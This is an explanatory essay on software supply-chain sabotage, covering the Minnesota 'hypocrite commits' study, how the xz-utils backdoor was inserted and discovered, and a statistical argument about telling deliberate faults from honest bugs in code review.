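The ethical dispute began in November 2020, months before the scandal, when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter and several people objected that the researchers had experimented on kernel developers without asking them. Four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, then wrote to the conference. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they said there was no sign of any ethics review and asked the organizers to reconsider. They also warned that automatic systems copy kernel changes into other versions, and might copy a vulnerable commit without the later correction. They believed that exploitable code had gone into the kernel. They were wrong, but they had no way of knowing because the researchers had not revealed which patches were theirs.

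At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) decides whether a study involves human subjects and, if so, whether it may go ahead. Wu and Lu wrote in the paper that Minnesota's IRB had ruled that the experiment was not human research and had issued an exemption letter, but they didn't mention that this happened after the experiment. In their December 2020 FAQ, they admitted that they had not applied at the start, because they "honestly did not think this is human research". After accepting the paper, the conference's organizers told them to consult the IRB.

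IEEE S&P's program committee later called its handling of this a mistake, since researchers should get such a ruling before they begin. It also found that the authors had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment. One committee member had briefly raised a possible ethical problem when reviewing the paper, but nobody followed it up because the reviews were so favorable, in the top 5% of submissions.

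Wu and Lu argued that they had studied a process, not the people in it. They said they had collected no personal data, blamed no maintainer, and kept the patches short to save reviewers' time. In the FAQ, they apologized for wasting some of that time anyway and said they could not think of a better method. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), which they signed with a colleague, explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers, if asked, "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches".

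This is a difficulty because a warning changes the behavior the experiment is meant to measure. René Mayrhofer, one of the four who had complained, addressed it in the comments on LWN. He considered wasted time a harm and the deception an aggravating factor. He wrote that ethics rules allow research without consent in rare cases where asking would defeat the purpose, but that an independent committee must then supervise the work, and the researchers may not decide for themselves which safeguards are enough.

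Another reader thought this was an overreaction to some minor time-wasting, since companies send their employees fake phishing emails without asking each of them first. Somebody replied that a senior person at the company would have authorized the exercise. That seems a better model for the kernel study too, since the researchers could have asked a few kernel leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers. The program committee instead suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which it believed would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

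The committee never agreed on whether the study was human-subjects research in the strict sense, but it concluded that the study had breached the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for computing research. It found that the study had disregarded the autonomy of the people it affected and had failed to weigh its risks properly against its benefits.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when a poor patch from a separate Minnesota project led Kroah-Hartman to suspect a second experiment and ban the university. The computer science department suspended the research on 21 April, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. In their letter to the conference, they wrote that they should have sought approval from the community's leaders beforehand, and that they did not want to benefit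 from an improperly conducted study or have others take it as a model. When the university apologized again in May, Cook accepted on the kernel mailing list and thanked the group for the many real bugs it had fixed over the years.

In their withdrawal letter, the authors gave only ethical reasons. They didn't correct the paper's account of the field test, which they had defended in their open letter two days earlier. The program committee's chairs had been planning a vote on whether to retract the paper on technical as well as ethical grounds, but the authors withdrew it before the vote.

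## How was the xz-utils backdoor hidden, and how was it found?

Whoever planted the backdoor in xz-utils first worked on the project for more than two years under the name Jia Tan, and by the end was publishing its releases. The Minnesota researchers, by contrast, wrote to the kernel developers as strangers.

xz-utils includes compression tools and a library, liblzma, that lets other programs use the same compression. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) traces the project to 2005, when a small group including Lasse Collin started it under another name. By 2021 Collin was maintaining it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby.

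Most of what the public knows comes from three people. Freund's message of 29 March 2024 describes the backdoor as he found it. Collin, whose wider project is called Tukaani, published a statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), and later a review of Tan's commits in order on the Tukaani website. The software engineer Russ Cox arranged the emails, commits and releases by date in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Their accounts disagree on some details, and Collin is the best witness to his own actions.

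### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Tan first wrote to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, offering a small settings file for text editors. Tan then sent more patches, which Cox considers harmless even in retrospect. On 7 February 2022, Collin accepted the first commit with Tan's email address on it.

Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) quotes an Ars Technica report that in 2021 Tan's account also changed another project, libarchive, replacing a function for printing text with a less secure one. Nobody noticed at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* dates the account's first suspicious commit to November 2021 and leaves open whether that commit was related to xz.

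On 22 April 2022, three days after Tan posted another patch, somebody called Jigar Kumar complained that patches "spend years on this mailing list". Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. On 19 May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might have a bigger role in the future. Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. Kumar then accused him of choking his own repository, and Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health and suggested handing over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

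Open-source projects have plenty of impatient users, so these messages could easily pass as ordinary complaints. They look more suspicious now because many of the addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, according to Cox, who cites the journalist Brian Krebs. Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Tan more control, and that the pressure worked. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted eight newcomers on the mailing list in this period, six of whom were never active outside it, but found no direct links between the accounts. It is also unclear how much the pressure achieved, since Collin was already talking about a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived.

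Tan joined the project's GitHub organization in October 2022 and by 30 December was merging commits without Collin. In March 2023 Tan changed xz's settings in oss-fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, so that its bug reports went to Tan.

Sources disagree about when Tan started making releases. Przymus and Durieux date the first to December 2022, while Cox says it was version 5.4.2, in March 2023. But according to the Tukaani review, Tan only signed the label for 5.4.2 in the repository, and Collin built and signed the archive himself. This matters because part of the backdoor was later included only in the archives, so Tan needed to be the one building them.

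Most of Tan's work was useful. Przymus and Durieux found that it consisted mainly of documentation and translations, along with some competent reviews of other people's code, and concluded that such a record is hard to tell from an enthusiastic volunteer's. Collin's verdict on many of the commits from 2022 and 2023 is "OK".

### What the backdoor did

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services on most Linux systems. The systemd library they used for this depended on liblzma, so the SSH server loaded liblzma too.

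An altered build script, found only in the release archives, extracted the hidden code from the supposed test files and put it into the library when a distribution built its package. The code then replaced a function that checks cryptographic keys during a login, so somebody with the right private key could run commands on the server without logging in.

Cox gives most of the dates below. The date of the Landlock change comes from the commit itself.

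| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Tan adds test files that contain the hidden code |
| 24 February | Tan publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | Debian adds 5.6.0 to its unstable version; Tan writes the Landlock change |
| 29 February | A developer proposes that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start seeing memory errors in liblzma |
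| 5 March | The systemd project accepts the proposal |
| 8 and 9 March | Tan commits supposed fixes and publishes 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Freund reports the backdoor privately |
| 29 March | Freund reports it publicly |

Once distributions adopted the systemd change, the backdoor could no longer have reached OpenSSH. Cox mentions the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's theory that this made the attacker hurry. Przymus and Durieux believe instead that Tan timed the release for the next versions of Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Both explanations are guesses based on the dates. The update requests that Cox lists concern Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu.

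### The parts that could not pass for a mistake

The test files and the build script were well hidden because people had good reason not to read either type of file. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests. According to a note in the xz repository, written long before Tan arrived, many of these had been made by hand, byte by byte, so they had no readable source code. A reviewer would therefore have expected a new test file to be full of meaningless bytes.

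Release archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so one more such script was no cause for alarm. A comparison of the archive with the repository would have shown it among many legitimate differences. One of Tan's commits told the version-control system to ignore the script. The Tukaani review calls this correct, since the genuine version of the file doesn't belong in the repository either.

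These innocent readings lasted until somebody looked at the contents and found things programmers don't do by accident. The script extracted disguised commands from a supposed test file and ran them. Freund also found that the resulting code tried to detect some debugging tools and stayed inactive unless certain conditions were met, apparently to make analysis harder.

Freund noted that version 5.6.0 didn't use the files for any tests. But Collin points out that the project's test script automatically picks up every file in the folder, so adding them was enough to have them decompressed as a test. Freund's observation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and the case against the files rests on their contents.

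### The dot that switched off a sandbox

Tan also made a change that could easily have been an accident. Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program sandbox itself, restricting what it can do so that an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. The xz command uses Landlock where it is available. The build process checks for it by trying to compile a tiny program that uses it. If this fails, it builds xz without the sandbox, as it should on a system too old to support Landlock.

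On 26 February Tan rewrote this test. Tan explained in the commit message that the old version only checked that one file existed, and that the new one would also check for the necessary system functions. This was a real improvement, and Collin confirms that they had discussed the need for it. But one line began with a stray dot, which made the test program invalid, so it never compiled and the build always left the sandbox out. Nobody saw an error, because failing to compile is one of the two normal results of such a test.

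The dot could have been a typo. Collin's review lists many harmless mistakes in commits that Tan handled, including a copy-and-paste error that broke a check for one compiler and a bug number with a missing digit. Cox notes that the records name Collin as the committer of the change containing the dot, and thinks it more likely that Collin overlooked the error than that someone forged the record.

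Collin removed the dot on 30 March, the day after Freund's public message, and called the check "sabotaged" in the title of the fix. The next day Loganaden Velvindron posted both commits in the thread under Freund's message and added that the weakened check had shipped in version 5.6.1. People now had reason to suspect the dot because they knew what else Tan had done, though the dot itself was no more suspicious than it had been a month earlier.

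Tan probably added the dot on purpose, since it disabled a security feature within days of the backdoor's release and Tan was a known saboteur. But nobody has established what it was for. Cox points out that the sandbox protects the xz command, while the SSH backdoor worked through liblzma. The backdoor's trigger also worked through a build system called Autotools, and the dot was in the file for a different one, CMake, where it couldn't help. Collin's fix and his review both place it there, although Cox locates it in the Autotools configure script. If an ordinary contributor had made the same error, Collin would presumably have corrected it and thought no more about it.

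Cox also dates the change to 28 February, two days after the date on the commit. The gap may arise because Git, xz's version-control system, records the date a change was written separately from the date it entered the project.

### Routine explanations for odd changes

Tan had to change the hidden code several times, and each change needed a public reason. The best documented case began on 4 March, when Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, started reporting errors from liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. According to Freund, the errors arose because the memory layout differed from the one the hidden code was written for.

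Users of Gentoo, another distribution, had also been reporting crashes since 24 February, which Cox attributes to a bug in legitimate new code. Tan fixed that bug on 5 March, then on 8 March committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". Tan actually fixed the errors the next day by replacing two of the test files. The commit message said that Tan had generated the original files from random data on one machine, and had now used "a constant seed" to make them easier to reproduce.

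To a maintainer, the changes in 5.6.1 would have looked like a prompt response to crash reports and a cleanup of test data, which was partly true. That explanation was no longer credible once Freund showed that the test files contained the exploit and that the changes were attempts to stop it from causing errors.

In an earlier case, Collin had made a remark about the dictionary size, a compression setting, and Tan used it in January 2024 as a reason to update one of the files. Collin later wrote that it was "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". A change that a maintainer has just prompted looks even less suspicious than an unprompted one. Collin's review also dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January, a month before the attack begins in Cox's timeline.

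Another change may have been innocent. In June 2023, someone called Hans Jansen sent patches that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum function when a program starts. Collin reworked them and Tan merged the result. The backdoor later used this mechanism to get control early. Cox accepts that the patches may have been an innocent optimization, but notes that Jansen has no other presence on the internet and reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether the patches were part of the attack. In July 2023, Tan also switched the mechanism off in Google's automatic tests, saying it was incompatible with an error-checking tool. Cox thinks this too may have been innocent.

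Tan didn't always accept an innocent explanation when one was available. Before version 5.4.5 was officially released, Collin noticed that its archives had the wrong file permissions, which was harmless. He thought Tan had probably used the standard packaging command instead of the project's own. Tan wouldn't admit this, although doing so would have been the easiest way to stop Collin's questions. In the Minnesota experiment, by contrast, the sender calling himself James Bond had readily apologized for a planted bug. How a contributor responds to correction therefore seems a poor guide to intent.

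### How Freund found it

Andres Freund works for Microsoft and develops PostgreSQL, a widely used database. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends that he had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years, much of that time on performance, and that this experience gave him a good start in finding such problems.

In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Andres Freund explained that he had been running very precise timing tests and wanted as little as possible to be happening on the machine. He saw that the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on logins that failed immediately because the username was wrong. He measured where the time went and found that much of it was in liblzma, in code that his measuring tool couldn't match to any named function. Then he remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after he had installed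 some updates.

Freund wrote that he did not notice the backdoor's delay while logging in, though the story is often told that way. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026), for example, says he noticed a half-second delay as he logged in to a test machine. In his public message, he reported that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it, which matches the half second. Most of the delay came from the hidden code searching memory for what it needed.

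Freund first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same material in the xz project's own releases. Since the project seemed to be involved, he didn't report the bug there. He wrote to Debian and to a private mailing list for distributions on 28 March, and to the public oss-security list the next day. He said that he wasn't a security researcher and had not analyzed everything.

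Freund said on LWN that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences". Nobody found the backdoor by reviewing Tan's commits or checking Tan's signatures, which were genuine. Both of Freund's clues were side effects of the code running, and he could follow them without suspecting anyone.

### Which systems had received it

Debian put 5.6.0 into its unstable version on 26 February and into testing, the version that becomes the next stable release, on 5 March. It moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March, one day before Freund's report, and then went back to an older version. Red Hat announced that the backdoored releases had shipped in Fedora Rawhide, a development version, and in the beta of Fedora 40. The Verge's *How one volunteer stopped a backdoor from exposing Linux systems worldwide* reported that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected. Arch Linux and Gentoo had also picked up the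 new releases, but they don't connect OpenSSH to systemd's library, so the backdoor could not reach the SSH server.

Tan had been trying to spread the backdoor to more Linux distributions. A reply to Freund (AndresFreundTec) on Mastodon quotes a Fedora packager who said Tan had been in touch with him for several weeks, wanting the new version included in Fedora because of its "great new features". On 28 March Tan asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 from Debian.

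Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Debian stopped building packages on 30 March to rebuild the machines that make them, in case the malicious code had infected those machines. Collin released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May. According to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers at the security company Binarly found in August 2025 that several ready-made Debian systems on the download site Docker Hub still contained the backdoor, and Debian's developers declined to remove these systems because they considered them historical artifacts.

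### Was Tan complicit or compromised?

Even after the payload was unpacked, Tan might have claimed that an intruder had taken over Tan's computer and published the releases from there. Freund doubted this explanation because the committer had also written messages about the supposed fixes. An intruder would have had to write those too, and keep up the activity for several weeks, without the computer's owner noticing.

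The contacts with Fedora and Ubuntu, which came out later, support Freund's view. So does the fact that nobody has identified a real Jia Tan whose computer somebody could have broken into.

GitHub suspended both Collin's and Tan's accounts, and restored Collin's on 2 April. In his first statement, which another subscriber copied into the thread under Freund's message on 30 March, Collin said that Tan had created and signed the 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 archives, that he himself had made every archive carrying his own signature, and that Tan had never had access to the project's original website. Cox found no sign that Collin had meant any harm. The provenance records were much better than in 2003, when the log entries carried the name of a developer who denied making them. The xz records lead reliably to one account, but they don't show who was using it.

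### Innocent changes that looked guilty

After the disclosure, people rechecked everything Tan had touched and reported problems that did not exist. Collin's review took until 29 May, and he left out the folder of GitHub settings, which he had never reviewed.

Some readers were alarmed that Tan had recently shortened the project's instructions for reporting security holes. Collin had already asked Tan to simplify related forms and thought the shorter instructions were reasonable.

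A set of kernel patches from 20 March, which Collin himself had sent, caused more worry. They would have listed Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. In a message archived by Openwall (2024), a developer who had first thought the patches were safe took this back after somebody pointed to a line in which a script runs whatever text the xz program prints. He called it scary and said it "sort of makes sense in isolation", which could also be said of much honest code.

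Przymus and Durieux report that the review confirmed eight malicious commits. Collin also mentions eight, as the number he would have had to drop to purge the malicious files from the project's history. His count differs slightly from the number of commits made in bad faith, because the Landlock change added no malicious file and he repaired it by deleting one character.

### Who was Jia Tan?

The best-known attempt to identify Jia Tan used the time zone setting that Git records with each commit. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits with Tan as author, including copies on different branches. Of these, 676 were set eight hours ahead of universal time, which fits China and several of its neighbors. The other 14 were two or three hours ahead, depending on the season. From this pattern, Colomar guessed that Tan lived in China and worked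 for Israel. He was particularly suspicious of two large commits from 12 February 2024.

Two days later Colomar corrected part of this. Some of the odd times on recent commits were Collin's, copied over when Tan moved Collin's commits to a different point in the history. The Tukaani review also explains the two large commits. Collin had asked for that work, made small edits to it, and committed it under Tan's name by agreement. His own commits from that winter are set to UTC+2. The remaining 676 commits show only how Tan's computer was set, which any user can change.

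Jacob Bachmeyer, whose script had helped Colomar find the mistake, doubted in a message archived by Openwall (2024) that anyone would find enough evidence to establish who was responsible. FOSS Force reported in July 2026 that the developer's identity was still unknown. It is also uncertain how many people were involved. BTW Media notes that Cox's timeline supports the dates of the messages and commits but doesn't prove that one person or organization was behind all the accounts. In August 2026, Collin's statement still described his article on how the backdoor got into his releases as unfinished.

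## Can reviewers tell sabotage from an honest mistake?

In April 2021 several kernel developers mistook a poor but honest patch from the University of Minnesota for another act of sabotage. They then re-reviewed 435 earlier commits and published a verdict on each. The verdicts show how often honest commits were faulty in a group that people had good reason to distrust.

### The false alarm

On 6 April Aditya Pakki, who worked with Lu, sent a patch for the kernel's network file system code. Pakki had written other papers with Wu and Lu, but not the one on hypocrite commits. According to Edge, one developer questioned the patch the next day and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending "known-invalid patches" for the sake of a professor's paper. Pakki said the patches came from a new static analyzer, a program that looks for bugs in code without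 running it, and admitted that its "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman didn't believe this explanation.

Others had started looking through Pakki's older work. Romanovsky (2021), in *[PATCH] SUNRPC*, wrote that he had read four accepted patches and that three of them added security holes. He believed the bugs were deliberate. Later that day he said another accepted commit, in a network driver, had a "built-in bug". The developers who re-reviewed that commit marked it correct.

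On 21 April, Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, proposed undoing 190 commits from university addresses, saying that people there had submitted commits in "bad faith". Another 68 needed checking by hand. Other developers had already repaired or removed some of these, which he called proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong". He also told maintainers to reject anything new from the university by default.

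Lu protested that his students had sent all their commits in good faith. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, asked how anyone could know that this wasn't "part of some obscure follow-up study". The question was fair, because Lu had already run one secret experiment and would have said the same thing if he were running a second.

By the next morning people had asked to keep 24 of the 190 commits, according to Mukherjee (2021), in *[resend] revert series of umn.edu commits for v5.11.y*, who was preparing the same reversals for older kernel versions. Linus Walleij saw nothing wrong with two fairly trivial fixes in his area, and Kroah-Hartman dropped both from his list of reversals. On 22 April Cook announced on the mailing list that the Technical Advisory Board was investigating and that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith.

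### What the re-review found

The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board published its results on 5 May.

| Verdict | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of repair | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already repaired or removed | 25 |
| Obsolete, because the code they changed had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |
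| Total | 435 |

In its list of individual verdicts, the board marked 37 of the original 190 commits as faulty, so about four in five of the commits that Kroah-Hartman wanted to undo were fine. He mistakenly judged the whole collection by the commits that other people had already had to repair.

The 39 included the commit from "George Acosta", which the board kept in that category even though it considered the code valid. Excluding it, there were 64 faulty commits: 38 that needed repair, 25 that developers had already dealt with and one that its author withdrew. The University of Minnesota said that only four patches, all from August 2020, were part of the hypocrite-commits study, and that its researchers had sent all the others in good faith.

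Nobody could prove from the code that the 64 faulty patches were honest mistakes. They are treated as honest because the university said they were, most came out of published research on bug-finding tools, and no evidence of another secret experiment has turned up. If somebody had hidden a deliberate fault among them and kept quiet, the re-reviewers would probably have recorded it as another mistake.

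The board had set out to determine the intent behind any flawed patches, and its list marks attempted hypocrite commits with their own letter. Only the Acosta commit has that letter, although its code was valid. The reviewers knew the sender's intent from the false name and the researchers' own disclosure, and could not have learned it from the code.

On 6 May Pavel Machek pointed out on the mailing list that the University of Minnesota had deceived nobody in 2021, and asked whether the kernel developers owed an apology too. Cook left that question to Kroah-Hartman, but said he had tried to correct "incorrect assumptions about the intent" of the older patches.

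### Does malice leave a mark?

During the re-review, dsommers (2021) argued on LWN, in *An update on the UMN affair*, that open-source communities needed to learn how to detect this kind of attack. Al Viro asked in reply what malicious intent had to do with it. He wanted evidence that a patch that is part of a malicious plan has "recognizable features" that make it easier to catch than an innocent bug. A week earlier, in a message that Viro quoted, Christoph Hellwig had similarly written that malice in this area is "almost indistinguishable from normal incompetence".

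Viro argued that a careless programmer and a saboteur can write the same patch, which does the same damage either way. A saboteur's patch may therefore show no signs of malice for a reviewer to find. Viro preferred research on careless review, which would help maintainers reject bad patches of every kind.

The re-review supports him, at least on the text of small patches. One of the 39 commits that needed repair dealt with an error in an old graphics driver. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the patch "looks" correct, but that the driver would carry on after the error and immediately fail horribly. He called it a "fake" fix. It could have passed for a hypocrite commit, but it was one of dozens of honest mistakes.

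Checking a patch's stated reasons also takes a lot of work. One commenter under Edge's article observed that the Minnesota patches all gave a good justification, and that a reviewer who wanted to be sure would have had to repeat the analysis the sender claimed to have done. Another, commenting on LWN's report of the findings, thought the April patches were so bad that nobody could have distinguished them from patches sent in bad faith. That may be right, but it's a reason to reject them as bad patches, which the file system developers had done within two days without accusing anyone.

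Viro was talking about faults that resemble ordinary bugs. For those, the claim is nearly true by definition, since a plainly deliberate backdoor would not be deniable. The claim would be wrong if applied to all sabotage, because some sabotage shows clear signs of intent. Examples are the commands hidden inside a supposed test file in the xz case and the explicit triggers in the eleven backdoors that Thomas and Francillon examined.

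Sabotage and honest mistakes may still differ statistically. A saboteur wants a fault that is useful to an attacker, while accidents happen wherever programmers are careless or the code is difficult. A large collection of both might reveal a pattern that nobody could see in a single patch. But one would be hard to assemble, because the most successful deniable backdoors are presumably recorded as accidents, if anyone has found them at all.

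In April 2021, people inferred malice from the author's history. Pakki's patch came from the same university and professor as the hypocrite commits, and Roeck's reply to Lu began with "Fool me once". It was reasonable to trust Lu's group less. But the developers went further and treated each bug they found as evidence of malice, although honest contributors also produce bugs. One commenter on Edge's article noted that trusted, long-term developers contribute most of the kernel's faults, as one would expect, since they write most of the code. A good history can also mislead, as Jia Tan's two years of useful work did.

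How a change arrives can be much better evidence of intent than the code itself. In 2003, the forged log entries outside the normal process were far stronger evidence than the two lines of code. The route should also have counted in Pakki's favor. The hypocrite-commits paper described using a made-up Gmail account, whereas Pakki's patches came from a university address under a real name. This did not prove good faith, because a second experiment might have used a different method, but it made the patches a poor match for the first one. Reviewers also can't use the route to detect a saboteur who sends patches in the ordinary way under an established name.

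Kroah-Hartman defended the mass reversal as a precaution, writing that it was "better to be safe". This reasoning doesn't depend on proving malice, but undoing a correct fix brings the old bug back. Viro called the default rejection of new patches "nonsense" for a similar reason. He asked whether the developers should leave a real bug in place if somebody at Minnesota posted it with a correct fix and a proof.

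### Why most faulty commits are honest

Even good evidence of sabotage may not be enough, because honest faults are so much more common. The re-review gives a rough idea of how much more. Of the 435 commits, 64 were honest and faulty, or about 15%. Suppose that 1 commit in 10,000 is sabotage, and that every act of sabotage contains a fault. Then a collection of 10,000 commits would contain one deliberate fault and about 1,470 accidental ones:

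```
odds that a faulty commit is honest
    = share of honest commits that are faulty / share of commits that are sabotage
    = 0.147 / 0.0001
    = about 1,470 to 1
```

Nobody knows the true rate of sabotage, so 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. It is probably too high for the kernel, because with about 13,000 changes in each release, it would mean more than one act of sabotage per release. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a faulty commit is about 14,700 times more likely to be an honest mistake than sabotage.

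A reviewer can adjust these odds using whatever else is known about a commit. A feature that is ten times as common in sabotage as in honest mistakes cuts the odds from 1,470 to 1 down to 147 to 1, so an honest mistake is still far more likely. The evidence has to favor sabotage by a factor of 1,470 to make the two equally likely.

Several weaker clues can add up to that. If three independent clues are each twelve times as common in sabotage as in honest mistakes, the combination is 1,728 times as common. But clues often aren't independent. For instance, a change may both look odd and lack a good explanation because its author didn't understand the code.

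The seriousness of a fault is some evidence of whether it was deliberate. Many of the 64 faulty commits mishandled errors or failed to release memory in drivers that few people use, which a saboteur would not usually choose. Suppose that only one honest fault in 50 is useful to an attacker, and that every deliberate fault is. For a useful fault, the odds would then fall to about 29 to 1 in favor of an honest mistake. Those odds justify looking more closely at who wrote the fault and how it arrived, but not accusing anyone.

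By the same arithmetic, the developers were wrong in April 2021 to treat bugs in the work of Lu's group as good evidence that the group was still planting them. They had good reason to assume a much higher rate of sabotage for the group than for other contributors. But even if one in ten of its commits had been sabotaged, and 15% of the honest ones were faulty, a faulty commit would still have been slightly more likely to be an honest mistake than sabotage, at odds of about 1.3 to 1.

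Reviewers confirmed about eight malicious commits by Jia Tan, and Colomar counted 690 with Tan as author, including duplicates. If Tan made honest mistakes at the Minnesota rate, there would have been roughly 100. So the stray dot in the Landlock check isn't suspicious simply because Tan merged it. The case that it was sabotage also depends on its effect and timing.

Some evidence is strong enough to establish sabotage on its own. Honest contributors practically never hide commands in a test file and have the build script run them, and they don't forge a colleague's name in a log. Evidence of either act would far outweigh odds of 1,470 to 1 against sabotage.

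### How far to trust the 15%

The board selected the 435 commits because of who had written them, so they are not a random sample of the kernel's history. Most came from projects in which the researchers built a tool to find one kind of bug, ran it over the kernel and sent in fixes for what it reported. People who repair hundreds of places in code they don't otherwise work on may make more mistakes than its maintainers would, or they may make fewer because each patch is so small.

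The results differ greatly from one project to the next, even though the same few people were responsible:

| Research project | Commits, approximately | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the kernel checks once but not again after they may have changed | 21 | 0 |
| Mismatched steps in error handling | 67 | 2 |
| Memory leaks in specialized modules | 74 | 5 |
| Overly drastic reactions to errors | 23 | 2 |
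| Missing checks, using context to judge which ones matter | 112 | 28 |
| Security checks identified automatically | 52 | 19 |

The last two projects account for 47 of the 64 faulty commits. Both mostly added checks for operations that might fail. Such a check is easy to add, but it's harder to work out what the program should do if the operation fails, and many of the patches got that wrong. The overall rate of 15% therefore reflects the mix of projects as much as the people. Someone who knew only the last project, where more than a third of the commits were faulty, might well have suspected sabotage.

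The verdicts are uncertain. The reviewers were looking for faults, which should have helped them find some, but they had to check hundreds of commits in two weeks. The key to the board's list describes the good commits only as "apparently correct". The re-review also covered only accepted commits, so the rate of mistakes before review would be higher.

Other figures also show that honest faults are common, but they don't give a better rate. In a 2018 message that Viro quoted, Geert Uytterhoeven counted 660 commits between two test versions of the kernel. Of these, 245 (37%) had a tag naming an earlier commit whose fault they fixed. That share is unusually high because developers are supposed to send fixes at that stage of a release, but each tag still identifies a mistake that got past review.

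Even if only 5% of honest commits were faulty, the odds would still be 500 to 1.

### Honest bugs that looked like backdoors

Some accidental bugs have been so damaging that people suspected a backdoor. In 2006 Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's package of the encryption library OpenSSL, removed two lines from its random number generator because the memory checker Valgrind had complained about them. One of the lines was essential, and without it the only thing that varied between runs was a process number, which on most systems had 32,768 possible values. An attacker could try them all and reconstruct the secret keys that Debian users had generated. Nobody noticed until Luciano Bello found the fault in 2008.

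The records suggest an honest mistake. A user had reported the warnings in Debian's public bug tracker. Before making the change, Roeckx described it on an OpenSSL mailing list under his own name and asked for opinions, and an OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favor if it helped with debugging. Anyone could see why Roeckx wanted the change and how he came to think it was safe.

Jia Tan also gave Valgrind warnings as a reason for changing code, so a believable reason doesn't show that a change is honest. But people could check these explanations. The lines Roeckx removed did cause the warnings he described, while Tan's explanations were false. A false explanation is strong evidence of deception, but a true one is weaker evidence of honesty, because a hypocrite commit also fixes a real problem.

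Apple's "goto fail" bug of 2014 left more room for doubt. The code that checks a website's identity for secure connections contained a duplicated line, which made the program skip the rest of the check and report success. An attacker on the same network could therefore impersonate a secure site. Adam Langley, a security engineer at Google, thought it was just a mistake. Programmers do duplicate lines by accident, through a slip in a text editor or when a tool merges two versions of a file.

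The blogger John Gruber noticed that the bug first appeared in iOS 6, released in September 2012, and that Apple joined PRISM, the US National Security Agency's program for collecting data from internet companies, in October 2012, according to leaked agency documents. Gruber was willing to believe that the agency had found and exploited the bug, but not that it had planted it. The timing is weak evidence even that the agency exploited the bug. Apple releases a new version of iOS every autumn, so a bug introduced in 2012 was quite likely to appear near that date.

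Apple published the source code of its releases, but not the history of individual changes. Outsiders could see the extra line but could not tell who had added it, in what circumstances, or whether anyone had reviewed it. An accident is much more likely than sabotage because most such errors are accidents, but outsiders did not have the kind of evidence that cleared Roeckx.

When researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, in April 2014, anyone could use the public commit history to trace it to Robin Seggelmann, a German programmer who had submitted the code on New Year's Eve 2011. He told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that he had forgotten to check a length and that the reviewer had missed it too. A denial alone is weak evidence, but his account fitted the code, and he had done other work on the same feature under his own name. The date, which some people found suspicious,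 is little evidence either way because volunteers often work during holidays.

### Contests and experiments

The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, asked programmers to write code that looked innocent but secretly misbehaved. The judges preferred entries whose flaws would pass for honest mistakes if discovered. The winning programs are good evidence that a skilled programmer can write code that would fool an expert, but they don't show how often this would work. Contestants could design a whole program around the deception, the public saw mainly the best entries, and the judges knew from the start that every entry was deliberately deceptive. A maintainer reading ordinary patches doesn't know which of them, if any, are malicious, and also has to avoid accusing honest contributors.

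Experiments on code review have measured how often reviewers find bugs, though mostly accidental ones. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious, in the hope of catching saboteurs, would therefore probably produce more false alarms too.

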